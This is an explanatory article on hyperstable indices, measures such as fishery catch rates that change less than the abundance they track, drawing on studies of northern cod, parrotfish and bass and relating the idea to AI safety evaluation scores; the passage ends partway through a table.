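# Hyperstable safety metrics: when a measure stays flat while the thing it measures gets worse

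## What does it mean for a metric to be hyperstable?

A metric is hyperstable when it changes proportionally less than the quantity it stands for. The term comes from fisheries science, where the metric is usually a catch rate, such as kilograms of cod per hour of trawling, and the quantity is the amount of fish in the sea. A fleet can keep up something close to its old catch rate while the stock shrinks, because skippers go where the remaining fish are. Managers who take the catch rate at face value then allow too much fishing, which is one explanation for the overfishing of the northern cod off Newfoundland in the 1980s. (Control engineers use the same word for an unrelated property of feedback systems.)

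Developers of AI systems seem to have a similar measurement problem. They want to know how often a model will misbehave in real use. They can't observe real use before release, so they rely on tests, and testers tend to look where they have found problems before. A safety score might stay level while the system becomes less safe, merely because of where the testers look. Fisheries scientists have studied this kind of error for decades. They have an equation for it and, for some fish stocks, a second measurement to check the first against. Whether their results carry over to AI is an open question, and answering it requires some exact definitions.

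### Catch rates as an index of abundance

Biologists can estimate how many fish a body of water holds by closing off a stretch and counting the fish inside, or by tagging some fish, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch is tagged. Hubert and Fabrizio, in *Relative Abundance and Catch per Unit Effort*, note that in many freshwater fisheries these methods take more time and money than managers can spare. At sea, the usual alternative is an independent survey, in which a research vessel tows a standard net at sites selected statistically, regardless of where a skipper would expect a good haul. Hicks (2013), in *The utility of catch-per-unit-effort*, a dissertation on long-lived fish, prefers surveys in principle but points out that many stocks have too few of them to show a trend. *Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment* (2024), a summary of good practice, treats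 catch rates as particularly important where surveys are missing.

Catch rates, by contrast, cost little because they come from records of fishing that would happen anyway. The series often go back further than any survey, and fishers know the numbers from their own work. Hicks mentions that as early as 1900, Garstang used the catch rates of English trawlers to support the view that bottom fisheries are exhaustible.

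The standard form is catch per unit effort (CPUE): the catch divided by the effort spent to get it, with effort in hours of trawling, days at sea or whatever suits the fishery. CPUE is an example of an index, a number that is easy to collect and that people use to follow a quantity that is hard to measure. The thing it stands for, here the abundance of fish, is the true quantity. The link between them is a single equation:

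CPUE = C / f = q × N

Here C is the catch, f is the effort, N is the average abundance over the season, and q is the catchability. Catchability is the ratio of CPUE to abundance, which can be read as the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. Suppose a stock has a million fish and an hour's trawling takes one fish in every 100,000. CPUE is then 10 fish an hour. If the stock halves and q stays constant, CPUE drops to 5. The manager can see the halving without knowing q, as long as q stays constant.

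Hicks derives the equation above from a model that Baranov published in 1918, in which a stock loses fish to natural causes at one rate and to fishing at another, F. The catch accumulates at the rate F × N. If F is proportional to effort (F = q × f), adding up over a season gives C = q × f × N, and dividing by f gives the equation. For F to be proportional to effort, each extra hour of trawling has to remove the same fraction of the stock, whoever does the trawling and wherever they do it. Citing Beverton and Holt's 1957 work, Hicks says this requires that the stock keep to an area of constant size, that the boats neither hinder nor help each other, and that fishing be random with respect to the fish. Baranov met these conditions by assuming immobile fish spread evenly over the ground. Real skippers do not fish at random, because doing so would soon put them out of business.

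Doubts about constant catchability go back at least to Paloheimo and Dickie, who in 1964 broke q into parts:

q = c × a / A

where c is the efficiency of the gear, a the area that one unit of gear sweeps, and A the total area that the stock occupies. The denominator is the troublesome part. If a dwindling stock draws together into half its former range, A halves and q doubles, with the same boats towing the same nets. Francis, Hurst and Renwick (2003), in *Quantifying annual variation in catchability for commercial and research fishing*, credit the 1964 paper with theoretical reasons to expect catchability to rise as a stock declines, and list several later authors whose data agreed. They add that many stock assessments nevertheless assume that catchability has nothing to do with abundance.

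### The power curve

If catchability does depend on abundance, the equation needs another parameter. The usual choice is to let q vary as a power of N, which turns the straight line into a curve:

index = a × N^b

The constant a (no longer the swept area) only sets the scale. The exponent b, which most fisheries papers write as β, determines how the index responds to changes in the true quantity. When b is 1, the index is proportional to the true quantity, as in the simple equation. When b is between 0 and 1, the index is hyperstable. When b is above 1, the index is hyperdepleted (some papers say "hypostable"), meaning that it changes proportionally more than the true quantity. When b is below 0, the index rises as the true quantity falls. The division into proportional, hyperstable and hyperdepleted comes from Hilborn and Walters's 1992 textbook *Quantitative Fisheries Stock Assessment*.

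Comparing two dates requires only b, because the constant a cancels out. The ratio of the later index to the earlier one equals the corresponding abundance ratio raised to the power b. A stock that has lost 80% of its fish has an abundance ratio of 0.2, which gives the following.

| Exponent b | Relation | Change in the index | Catchability multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hyperdepletion | falls 96% | 0.2 |
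| 1 | proportional | falls 80% | 1 |
| 0.7 | hyperstable | falls about 68% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | hyperstable | falls about 55% | 2.2 |
| 0 | hyperstable, completely flat | no change | 5 |
| −0.2 | inverse | rises about 38% | 6.9 |

In most of the hyperstable range, then, the index still falls, but by less than the stock does. At b = 0.7, the manager sees catch rates fall by two thirds, which is alarming but understates the real decline. The index stays completely flat only at b = 0, where each remaining fish must have become five times easier to catch. So saying that a metric stayed level while things got much worse is a much stronger claim than saying it was hyperstable.

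With b = 0.5, a 20% loss of fish lowers the index by only about 11%. Francis and colleagues put the typical scatter in New Zealand catch-rate series at 15 to 20% of the mean, so an 11% drop in a single year could easily be mistaken for chance variation. If catch rates have fallen by 20%, the stock has fallen by 20% at b = 1, 36% at b = 0.5 and 59% at b = 0.25.

A hyperstable index also gives a clear warning only late in the decline. If b = 0.5 and both the stock and the index are set to 1 before fishing starts, the index has fallen only to a half when the stock is down to a quarter. It loses the other half as the last quarter of the fish disappears, since a catch rate must reach zero when there is nothing left to catch. Hicks works out the general crossover point, the stock level at which a hyperstable index goes from falling more gently than a proportional one to falling more steeply.

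Errors on the two sides of b = 1 have different costs. Hyperdepletion makes a stock look worse than it is, so managers may close a fishery that could have stayed open. When Hicks simulated the management of a stock under each relation, hyperstability was the especially risky case for the fish, while hyperdepletion mainly cost catch in the short term. Taylor, Ortiz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of non-linear relationships between CPUE and abundance*, ran a similar exercise for porbeagle, a shark that longline boats catch by accident in the north-east Atlantic, with exponents from 0.25 to 4. Catch rules that relied on one common type of stock model, the surplus production model, did best with b at or near 1 and worse on either side. (Anyone who consults that paper should know that its introduction defines the two terms correctly and its methods section attaches them to the wrong values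 of b.)

Both departures occur in real fisheries. In 2001, Harley, Myers and Dunn fitted the power curve to 297 series that paired catch rates with survey data. More recently, a 2025 study found hyperstable catch rates in fourteen steelhead fisheries in British Columbia, according to *Science Friday*, a column from the angling conservation group Wild Steelheaders.

Survey data are essential because estimating b requires a separate estimate of N. On logarithmic scales, the power curve becomes a straight line with slope b, which can't be drawn from catch rates alone. A level catch rate fits a healthy stock with b = 1 and a collapsing stock with b = 0 equally well. The value of b can also change. Hicks regards a single exponent as a simplification that may describe one period of a fishery and fail for another. Fish that leave a heavily fished ground may drift back when fishing eases, and the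 relation between catch rate and abundance during a recovery need not match the relation during the decline.

### The corresponding terms in AI

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves acceptably, usually by giving it prompts or simulated tasks, and produces a score such as the percentage of responses that break a rule. Some evaluations use a challenge set, which is a collection of prompts that developers chose because they had caused failures before. It is the closest equivalent in AI testing to a skipper's list of good fishing grounds. Red teaming is a deliberate search for a model's failures by people or other models. Effort in red teaming means tester hours or the number of prompts sent. Once a model is in use, a monitor, which can be a person or a program, may review its outputs, actions or written reasoning.

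All of these give indices. For most purposes, the true quantity is the production rate, which is how often a given misbehaviour occurs per 100,000 assistant turns (model replies) in real use.

A challenge set will normally show a far higher failure rate than production does. This is harmless if the ratio between the two rates stays constant. Catchability can take any value, so a test that always exaggerates the production rate a thousandfold still tracks the trend. The test becomes misleading when the ratio changes. Suppose the production rate of some misbehaviour rises from 10 to 50 per 100,000 turns. (The ratio rule is the same as for fish, although the bad news is now a rise instead of a fall.) With b = 1, the failure rate on the test also rises fivefold. With b = 0.5 it slightly more than doubles, and with b = 0 it does not change. The b = 0 case could happen if a developer runs the same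 1,000 prompts on the old and new models and both fail on 30 of them, while all the additional failures occur in long tasks unlike any in the set. The score is correct for those 1,000 prompts but does not show that the production rate has risen.

A hyperstable metric also understates improvements. If failures in production fall to a fifth of their earlier level, the test will show a smaller drop, so a flat score is not evidence that safety has declined.

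### Noise and Goodhart's law

Two better-known problems with metrics are easily confused with hyperstability. The first is noise. An index scatters around its expected value because samples are finite and conditions vary. A larger sample reduces the scatter that comes from sampling, but it doesn't reduce hyperstability. For example, fishing for ten times as many hours on the same good grounds only makes the estimate of the catch rate on those grounds more precise.

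A study by Francis and colleagues illustrates how a precise measure can still be inaccurate. They examined 48 sets of results from New Zealand stock assessments, 30 based on commercial catch rates and 18 on research trawl surveys. Assessors had generally treated the catch rates as the noisier data, often assuming a scatter of 30 to 35%. To the researchers' surprise, the commercial series turned out to be steadier than the surveys. But they warn that a stock model may fit a catch-rate series very closely and still be wrong, because catch rates were not proportional to abundance, and that they could not use their data to distinguish such a case from one in which the index worked. Some assessors gave a suspect series wider error bars to reduce its influence. Francis and colleagues would rather change the assumption of proportionality, which seems right because widening the error bars does not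 correct the trend.

Hyperstability also differs from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a developer trains a model on the questions of a safety test, the score will improve whether or not the model has become safer. An index can be hyperstable even when nobody is trying to improve it. Skippers pursue high catch rates because their income depends on them, but they would work the same grounds if no scientist ever read the logbooks. Hyperstability can also arise without any choices by skippers. In Paloheimo and Dickie's formula, catchability rises when a stock contracts into a smaller area, even for boats that trawl at random within that area.

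An AI developer may well face both hyperstability and Goodhart's law at once, and the two problems need different fixes. Keeping test questions secret from the people who train the model guards against Goodhart's law, but a secret test that covers the same areas every year can still be hyperstable.

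## How can catch rates stay high while fish disappear?

A catch rate can stay level, or fall more slowly than the stock, for several reasons. Mosley, Dassow and colleagues (2022) list three for sport fishing in *Species differences, but not habitat, influence catch rate hyperstability*: anglers target places where fish gather, less skilled anglers give up, and tackle improves. A stock can also retreat into a smaller part of its range, as in Paloheimo and Dickie's formula. A fisher who needs time to land each fish, or whose gear is already full, may catch little more from a large stock than from a small one.

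### A smaller range at the same density

Suppose a fishing ground is divided into 100 cells, with 100 fish in each, or 10,000 in total. Fishing then removes 8,000. The remaining 2,000 gather in 20 cells, still at 100 per cell, leaving the other 80 empty.

The fish occupy fewer cells than before, but the density in those cells is unchanged, so a skipper who knows which cells hold fish lands the same catch. A research vessel that picks its cells at random finds four out of five empty, so its average drops from 100 fish per cell to 20, which matches the true decline. In Paloheimo and Dickie's terms, the occupied area A is a fifth of what it was and catchability for the skipper is five times higher, so b = 0 for the skipper and b = 1 for the survey.

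This assumes that the skipper finds the fish without spending any time searching. Suppose instead that checking a cell takes an hour and fishing an occupied one takes four. When every cell held fish, a full catch took five hours. After the decline, a skipper who searches at random has to check about five cells to find an occupied one, so the same catch takes nine hours. Catch per hour at sea falls by 44%, while catch per hour of trawling doesn't change. Whether the decline shows up in the catch rate therefore depends on whether the fishery counts search time as effort. Gordoa and Hightower (1991), in *Changes in Catchability in a Bottom-Trawl Fishery for Cape Hake (Merluccius capensis)*, note that searching is a large part of the work in many fisheries for open-water schooling fish, and that catch per hour of fishing may reflect only how tightly fish pack within a school.

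Real stocks seem to contract much less than the one in the grid. *Density-dependent changes in effective area occupied for sea-bottom-associated marine fishes* (Thorson, Rindorf and colleagues, 2016) examined how the area a stock occupies changes with its abundance. The relationship was strongest in the order of fish that includes cod, where area grows by an estimated 1.0% on average for every 10% increase in abundance. At that rate, a stock that lost 80% of its fish would lose only about 15% of its area, and density in the remaining area would still fall by about 76%. For boats trawling at random within the occupied area, the exponent would be about 0.9, which is barely hyperstable.

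*Spatio-temporal dynamics of a fish predator* reports a similar pattern in trawl surveys of eastern Baltic cod. The stock withdrew towards the south-west after a rapid decline in the 1980s, but its range shrank by only about 20%, and falling salinity further north may have contributed. Gordoa and Hightower estimated that the catchability of Cape hake off Angola and Namibia peaked when the stock was smallest, but they found no steady contraction in surveys from 1983 to 1989. The fish seemed to draw together in 1986 and 1987 and then spread out again, although the stock was still declining. The water was also colder than average when catchability peaked, so low abundance may not have been the cause.

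A shrinking range probably causes mild hyperstability at most. Catch rates stay nearly flat only if the fish bunch together within their range, in places where fishers know to look.

### Known gathering places

Many species gather at the same sites every year to spawn, and some gather daily to feed or sleep. The density at these sites can stay constant while the number of fish elsewhere falls or the gatherings become fewer, even if the stock's range stays the same. The conference abstract *Behavioral Drivers of Hyperstability in an Aggregating Reef Fish* describes tracking an endangered reef fish with acoustic receivers around two Caribbean islands. Every fish of breeding age joined a gathering each year, and overfishing lengthened the time they spent there, which gives fishers more time to catch them.

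In *The illusion of plenty*, Erisman, Allen and colleagues (2011) looked for this effect in two sport fish of southern California, barred sand bass and kelp bass. They used catch rates from 1963 to 2008 for party boats, which take paying anglers out to sea. The figures up to 2003 come from a *Los Angeles Times* database of daily catch reports. Their main independent measure was the number of fish drawn in with cooling water at three coastal power stations, which biologists had counted in 1,086 surveys from 1980 onwards. For kelp bass, they also had divers' counts from two reefs.

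Barred sand bass spawn in summer, in gatherings of tens to hundreds of thousands of fish at six main areas. Party boats took about 81% of their annual catch of the species in the three spawning months. The power-station counts fell by at least 90% after 1980, while the catch rate stayed roughly constant until 2003 and then collapsed. Across the 29 years with both measures, Erisman and colleagues found no correlation between them (r² = 0.00) and could not fit a power curve. They attribute this to anglers finding dense groups of fish at the few known sites until too few fish arrived to fill them.

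Kelp bass spawn in groups of tens to several hundred at most of the region's reefs and kelp beds. Erisman and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.44 to 0.59 for this species, depending on the survey they used. But the catch rate of kelp bass still fell by 90% after the mid-1960s, as anglers depleted one site after another. The paper describes both collapses as masked by hyperstability. That seems right for the sand bass but too strong for the kelp bass, whose falling catch rate was a warning for decades, even if it understated the loss.

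There are two further reasons for caution. First, the sand bass in the power-station counts averaged 18.6 cm long, which is below the species' size at maturity and well below the 12-inch legal minimum for anglers. A shortage of young fish would take some years to reach the anglers' catch, so part of the mismatch could be a delay. For kelp bass, the counts agreed well with divers' observations of adults, but no such check was available for sand bass. Second, Erisman and colleagues chose a fitting method that sets b equal to the spread of the catch rates divided by the spread of the counts, both on a log scale, so extra noise in the counts lowers b even if the underlying relation is proportional.

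The most extreme published result may be the one for bumphead parrotfish, a reef fish that can weigh over 50 kg and sleeps in schools in shallow water. In the Kia District of the Solomon Islands, men with underwater torches spear them at night. The trade grew rapidly after a local fisheries centre began buying speared fish in 2001. *Hyperstability masks declines in bumphead parrotfish (Bolbometopon muricatum) populations* (Hamilton, Almany and colleagues, 2016) compared places instead of years because the researchers had no long series of data. Twenty-two expert spearfishers helped them divide the reefs into nine zones, some heavily fished in the past and others only lightly. Over 21 months, staff at two buying centres recorded the catch, including fish from 165 night trips by parties of three to five men. In October 2012, divers made 146 timed swims at randomly selected sites and counted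 every parrotfish within ten metres on either side.

| Zone | Past fishing | Adults estimated from dives (tonnes) | Mean catch per night (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-C | heavy | 1.3 | 127 |
| 1-D | heavy | 1.7 | 189 |
| 3-C | light | 7.8 | 156 |
| 1-B | heavy | 18.5 | 72 |
| 1-A | heavy | 22.8 | 156 |
| 3-B | light | 40.1 | 92 |
| 2-A | light | 47.9 | 211 |
| 2-B | light | 51.7 | 244 |
| 3-A | light | 148.3 | 101 |

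The estimated stock varies more than a hundredfold between zones, while the catch varies only about threefold and doesn't clearly follow the stock. Boats did better in zone 1-C, which seemed almost empty, than in 3-A, which held the most fish. Hamilton and colleagues estimated b at 0.014, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.3. Without zone 3-A, the estimate rises to 0.15, which still means a nearly flat relationship between catch and stock.

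The spearfishers' method explains much of this. A party goes to a known sleeping site, searches it for 10 to 15 minutes, and moves on to the next if it finds no fish. One school is enough for a good night, and the largest catch, 647 kg, came from a single school in zone 1-C. Hamilton and colleagues propose that depleted schools merge, so that school size stays constant while the number of schools shrinks. If so, catches should vary more as the stock declines, and they did vary more in the zones with fewer fish. An average would hide that change, so it may be worth tracking how much catch rates vary as well as their average. In *Hyperstability*, The Nature Conservancy's article on the study, Hamilton recalled diving on reefs that were still yielding large catches and wondering where the fish were.

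Some of the numbers don't fit together, however. Multiplying trips by mean catch shows that the large parties alone took about 3.6 tonnes from zone 1-C, where the dive estimate was 1.3 tonnes, and about 3.0 tonnes from zone 1-D, where it was 1.7. Either fish moved in during those 21 months or the divers missed some schools, which is easy to do when most of the fish in a zone may be in one or two places. Both possibilities weaken the estimate of b. Hamilton and colleagues argue against movement between zones, partly because a parrotfish tracked elsewhere in the Solomons covered only 7.6 km of reef in three days, and each zone has at least 10 km of outer reef. The catch data may also be incomplete, because a boat that came home without fish would have left no record at the buying centres, although no spearfisher reported such a trip. The study is good evidence that catches were a poor guide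 to abundance in Kia, but weaker evidence that the exponent was almost exactly zero. It also compared zones at one time and did not follow any of them through a decline.

### Which anglers keep fishing

The average catch rate can fall by less than the stock does, even if each angler's catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. Suppose half the anglers on a lake catch six fish a day and the other half catch two, for an average of four. The stock halves, and so do the catches, to three and one. If the less skilled half then give up, the average among those still fishing is three. That is a drop of 25% instead of 50%, even though no one's skill has changed. Fisheries scientists call this effort sorting.

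The best evidence that skilled anglers keep catch rates high where fish are scarce comes from a 2013 study of rainbow trout in British Columbia by Ward and colleagues. *Experimental demonstration of catch hyperstability from habitat aggregation, not effort sorting* (Dassow, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reviews that study. On lakes open to everyone, catch rates were hyperstable, with an exponent of 0.42, and the lakes with the fewest trout attracted the most practised anglers, measured by days fished per year. The hyperstability disappeared on a set of experimental lakes where one angler did all the fishing. Skill may matter less than this suggests, since Monk and Arlinghaus found in 2018 that anglers who rated themselves highly caught bigger fish but not more of them.

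Most fisheries have both effort sorting and gathering places, so it is hard to tell which one keeps catch rates high. Catch rates at a spawning site could hold up because the fish are densely packed or because the beginners have left. Dassow and colleagues separated the two explanations with an experiment on Camp Lake in Wisconsin. They believe it was the first to change the number of fish deliberately.

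Camp Lake has two basins joined by a narrow channel. Once a week for 12 weeks in 2018, three anglers, drawn at random from a fixed pool of seven, fished the northern basin for two hours in the morning and two in the evening, moving along the shore and casting towards it. That night the researchers fished the same shoreline with electrofishing gear, which briefly stuns fish. They estimated the number of largemouth bass in the basin from the tagged fish they caught, then moved bass to or from the southern basin to set the next week's number. The same anglers also fished a nearby lake where nobody changed the stock, to check for effects of weather and season. The pool of anglers stayed the same throughout, so nobody could drop out for lack of success.

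The number of bass fell from 352 to 25 by week 11. Catch rates were hyperstable, with b = 0.47, or 0.42 after adjusting for the comparison lake, so hyperstability can occur without effort sorting. A limit on how fast the anglers could land fish is also an unlikely explanation, since they caught up to 12 an hour on the comparison lake and no more than about four on Camp Lake.

The exponent is rather uncertain because there are so few weekly data points. The p-value in the paper implies a 95% interval of very roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The catch rate also fell by more than 60%, from about 4 fish an hour to 1.5, as the number of bass dropped by nearly 80%, from 350 to 75. Columbia Basin Bulletin's news report *Study Looks At 'Hyperstability' Where Recreational Fishing Catch Rates High* overstates the result by describing the anglers' success as remaining high until only a few fish were left.

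Dassow and colleagues also recorded where each bass was caught and found no clustering along the shore, whether the stock was high or low. They think catch rates stayed high because bass prefer the shallow margin of a lake but also spend time in open water, so when fish are removed from the margin, others move in. Density near the shore then falls more slowly than the total, because part of the shortage is in open water, where nobody is fishing. They infer this from earlier tracking of bass in the same lake, and did not measure offshore density during the experiment. If they are right, anglers can produce hyperstable catch rates just by fishing near the bank, as they commonly do, without any special knowledge of where the fish are.

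Mosley and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Dassow's, tested a related prediction on a larger scale. If crowding into good habitat causes hyperstability, lakes with little good habitat should show it most strongly. They paired angler interviews with electrofishing surveys for six species, using 872 combinations of lake and year from 210 Wisconsin lakes. The strength of hyperstability differed between species, but habitat had no consistent effect on it. This is only weak evidence against the gathering explanation, because the study measured habitat indirectly, using lake area, shoreline shape and the density of lakeside buildings, a proxy for the amount of fallen wood in the water.

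Julie Charbonneau's recent study of steelhead in British Columbia used records of ordinary fishing, so it could not separate the causes. Wild Steelheaders reports that the data ran from 1972 to 2019, and that catch rates fell by 40% on average when steelhead declined by 50%. In a simulated decline of 90%, catch rates fell by 77%. These figures correspond to exponents of about 0.74 and 0.64, which indicate moderate distortion. Charbonneau's team suggests both gathering and effort sorting as causes. Even moderate distortion matters in British Columbia because, according to SFU News in *SFU study suggests data may be masking steelhead declines in B.C.* (2025), the province has more than 400 steelhead streams, few of them are regularly monitored, and anglers' reports are often the only information available.

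### Better equipment and a ceiling on the catch

Sonar, satellite navigation and mobile phones all shorten the search for fish, so an hour of fishing today may not be the same amount of effort as an hour thirty years ago. If these gains keep pace with a decline in fish, the catch per hour stays constant. Maggs, Mann and colleagues (2015), in *Traditional management strategies fail to arrest a decline in the catch-per-unit-effort*, studied long catch records for leerfish, a large predatory fish that South African anglers prize. Catch rates declined over the long term in all three groups of anglers, but the trend among competition shore anglers differed from that among other shore anglers. Maggs and colleagues attribute this difference to hyperstability in the competition data, caused mainly by rapid improvements in technology, technique and communication between anglers. The evidence is indirect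 because it compares one catch rate with another.

Unlike the other causes, better equipment such as new sonar raises the catch per hour whether the stock is falling, steady or growing. In a declining stock this looks like hyperstability, but in a recovering one it exaggerates the recovery. Fishing power often grows a little every year, so an exponent fitted to a long decline can include a good deal of technical progress, and it would be wrong to apply it once the stock starts to rebuild.

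A ceiling on the catch works differently again. Suppose it takes an angler two minutes to hook a fish when fish are plentiful, and eight minutes to land it, unhook it and cast again. That makes six fish an hour. If the stock loses 80% of its fish, hooking one takes ten minutes, but landing it still takes eight, so the angler catches 3.3 an hour. The catch rate has dropped by 44%. (The figure is the same as for the skipper who had to search for an occupied cell because the arithmetic is the same: a part of the time that grows as fish become scarce, plus a part that doesn't.) In general, if hooking a fish takes s/N minutes and handling it takes h,

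fish per minute = 1 / (s/N + h)

When the stock is very large, the first term almost vanishes and the catch rate levels off at 1/h. Each landed fish takes a constant amount of time to handle, so a larger stock shortens only the time between fish. Gear has similar limits, since a hook with a fish on it can't catch another and a full trap stops catching fish. This hyperstability is strongest when fish are abundant and fades as they become scarce, so it hides the early part of a decline better than the end. In principle, counting only the time spent searching corrects for it.

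Catches can stay flat because only some of the fish present will bite. Gary Marston, who writes the Wild Steelheaders column, once caught a few young steelhead and rainbow trout from a productive stretch of river, then snorkelled there and saw 25 more that had refused everything he offered. He gives a hypothetical example of a pool that holds 25 fish in a good year and ten in a bad one. If an angler can catch five before the rest take fright, the catch is the same in both years, but the share of the fish caught rises from 20% to 50%. Marston's observation is an anecdote, but his example shows how a constant catch can hide a decline while putting more pressure on the remaining fish.

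### Catch rates that fall faster than the stock

Fish can also become harder to catch as a fishery develops, which produces hyperdepletion. One reason is that some fish are easier to catch than others, and these are caught first. Suppose a stock has 200 bold fish and 800 wary ones, and a bold fish is ten times as likely to take a hook in any given hour. By the time 10% of the wary fish have been caught, so have about 65% of the bold ones. The stock is down by 21%, but the catch rate is down by 49%, because bold fish made up most of the catch. This corresponds to an exponent of nearly 3. Once the bold fish are gone, the catch rate is roughly proportional to the number of wary fish left, so the exponent moves back towards 1.

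The other reason is that fish learn. A fish that has been caught and released may avoid hooks for some time, so the catch rate on a busy lake can fall with hardly any loss of fish. *Empirical Evidence for Species-Specific Export of Fish Naïveté* reports that fish of one species, *Serranus scriba*, were easier to catch close to a no-fishing marine reserve than further away, where they had more experience of hooks. Catch rates could therefore decline with distance from the reserve even if the density of fish did not.

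The same paper notes that schooling, or a shift towards more skilled anglers, can outweigh this wariness and make catch rates hyperstable. An exponent near 1 may therefore mean only that opposing effects cancel out in that fishery. If anglers then acquire better sonar, or the fish stop gathering at the old sites, the balance changes and the catch rate is no longer a reliable measure of abundance.

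## Did catch rates hide the collapse of the northern cod?

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland, as far south as the northern Grand Bank, and once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when vessels from twelve countries other than Canada took most of it, and fell to about 140,000 tonnes by 1978. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, cut the foreign allocations and set quotas meant to let the stock rebuild. Catches were 230,000 to 266,000 tonnes a year for most of the 1980s. The government closed the fishery in 1992. By then the spawning stock had fallen from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to 22,000 tonnes, according to figures in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* (Myers and Cadigan, 1994).

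In the standard account, catch rates hid the decline. Trawlers with ever better equipment worked the densest remaining shoals, so their catch per hour stayed high. Government scientists took this as a sign of a healthy stock, and quotas stayed too high until hardly any fish were left. The broader story of mismanagement was still being told in 2021, when Schijns, Froese and colleagues, in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, described the stock as the most spectacular example of an industrial trawl fishery crashing a stock within a few decades under seemingly sophisticated management.

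There is good evidence that catch rates did not track the size of the stock in the last years before the closure, but much weaker evidence that this caused the collapse.

### Trawling on the last dense ground

Rose and Kulka published a study of the trawlers' catch rates in 1999. They used observers' records of 275,488 trawl sets (a set is one lowering and hauling of the net) and acoustic surveys, which estimate the amount of fish from the echoes of sound pulses. They looked most closely at the Bonavista corridor, a route that migrating cod follow across the continental shelf. The biomass of cod in the corridor fell from over 450,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 300,000, then to about 125,000, and by 1993 to under 25,000. Yet catch rates there rose until the fishery closed in 1992.

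The cod had crowded together. The area of dense cod shrank from 1,250 km² to 500 km² and then to less than 100 km², and the area the trawlers fished shrank with it. Rose and Kulka call this hyperaggregation, meaning that fish pack more tightly as their numbers fall and the fleet concentrates on the same spots.

In hyperaggregation, the remaining fish crowd together more densely as their range shrinks. In the earlier example of a ground with 100 cells, the 2,000 surviving fish gathered in 20 cells at the old density, and the skipper's catch rate stayed level. If they instead crowded into 10 cells at twice that density, the catch rate would double even though 80% of the fish had gone.

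Rose and Kulka found that the relationship between catch rates and biomass depended on the area measured. For the stock as a whole, the correlation was −0.45, so catch rates tended to be higher when there were fewer cod. Biomass accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in catch rates, but the negative correlation still made them a misleading guide to abundance. The correlation was positive in the north, where the cod disappeared first, and negative in the south, where trawlers found the remaining concentrations. A manager who had looked only at northern catch rates would have seen the decline.

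They also compared catch rates with the local density of fish and found an exponent of 0.53, which means that a trawler on ground with half the density catches about 31% less per hour, instead of 50% less. With any exponent between 0 and 1, catch rates still fall when density falls, only more slowly. The rising catch rates in the corridor must therefore have had another cause, and crowding is the obvious candidate. If a stock halves while density doubles on the ground where boats fish, the catch rate there rises by about 44%.

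The corridor figures cover only 1990 to 1993. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings (1996) used a longer record, the government's research surveys, and sorted the tows by how much cod each caught.

| Catch in a survey tow | Share of tows in 1981 | Share of tows in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| over 500 kg | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

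Areas with a moderate amount of cod almost disappeared, while the share of very large catches held steady until 1992 and then fell to zero. If typical tows in the three groups had caught 20, 250 and 1,000 kg (weights invented for illustration), the survey average would have dropped from about 85 kg to 39 kg, but the catches of a trawler that fished only the densest patches would have stayed the same. Hutchings proposes that there was a small, constant number of dense aggregations, each surrounded by thinner concentrations of cod that replenished it as boats removed fish.

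This doesn't quite match the acoustic surveys, in which the dense ground was already shrinking before the closure. A share of 1.5% is only three tows in every 200, so the trawl survey could measure rare patches only coarsely, and the acoustic figures are probably the better guide to their extent. In both records, the decline was much harder to see where trawlers worked.

Myers and Cadigan also measured the crowding with the Gini index, which economists use to describe income inequality. The index would be zero if cod were spread evenly over the survey's 76 zones, and it rises as more of the fish occupy less of the area. It increased between 1981 and 1992, and the increase began well before 1991. They point out that crowding lets a fleet take a larger share of the stock without fishing any harder.

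### How assessors used catch rates

Whether the catch rates did any damage depends on how government scientists estimated the size of the stock. Their method, sequential population analysis, works backwards from the catch. Nearly all the cod born in 1965 were dead by the early 1980s, so adding the number caught at each age to an allowance for natural deaths gives the number alive in each earlier year. For cod born in 1980 and still alive in 1986, that sum is incomplete. To complete it, assessors fit the calculation to an index, such as catch rates or a research survey, which gives them an estimate of how heavily fleets fished in the latest year.

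An error in the index therefore most affects the estimates for recent years, which matter most for setting the next quota. Estimates for earlier years become more stable as the fish are caught and recorded. Later researchers can then compare what assessors believed at the time with a better estimate, although that estimate still relies on an assumption about how many fish died naturally.

George Winters, a colleague of the assessors, objected to the use of catch rates while the fishery was still open. In a November 1986 working paper, he argued that the method of combining catch rates from different areas was biased and that scientists had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s. When he weighted each area using the research surveys, the catch-rate index fell between 1983 and 1985 instead of rising.

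Hutchings and Myers made the best-known case against the assessments in 1994. They named reliance on commercial catch rates as one of two main causes of the overfishing between 1977 and 1991. They noted that estimates based on catch rates showed the stock tripling from 1978 to 1988, whereas research surveys suggested little change. They also found that a power curve with an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5 described the relation between catch rates and stock size better than the straight line assessors had assumed. Walters and Maguire repeated much of this criticism in 1996.

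Some of the assessors had already conceded part of the point. In 1991, Baird, Bishop and Murphy wrote in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that assessments in the mid-1980s had given "inappropriate weight" to the commercial index. That index had more than tripled from 1978 to 1985, and they attributed part of the increase to a more efficient fleet. But the stock was also growing, and by their later estimate its biomass rose about two and a half times between the mid-1970s and 1984. If they are right about the fleet, the index exaggerated the recovery in those years, whereas a hyperstable index would have understated it.

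### Shelton's reply

The main reply to the critics is Shelton (2005), *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*. Shelton compared alternative relationships between catch rates and stock size, then re-estimated the historical stock from research surveys alone and compared the result with estimates that had used both surveys and catch rates. Catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

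*Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997), an earlier working document for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, gives many of the detailed reasons and goes through the assessments year by year. Murphy was also one of the three assessors who had criticised their own use of catch rates in 1991.

| Assessment | What assessors used to estimate the latest stock size |
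|---|---|
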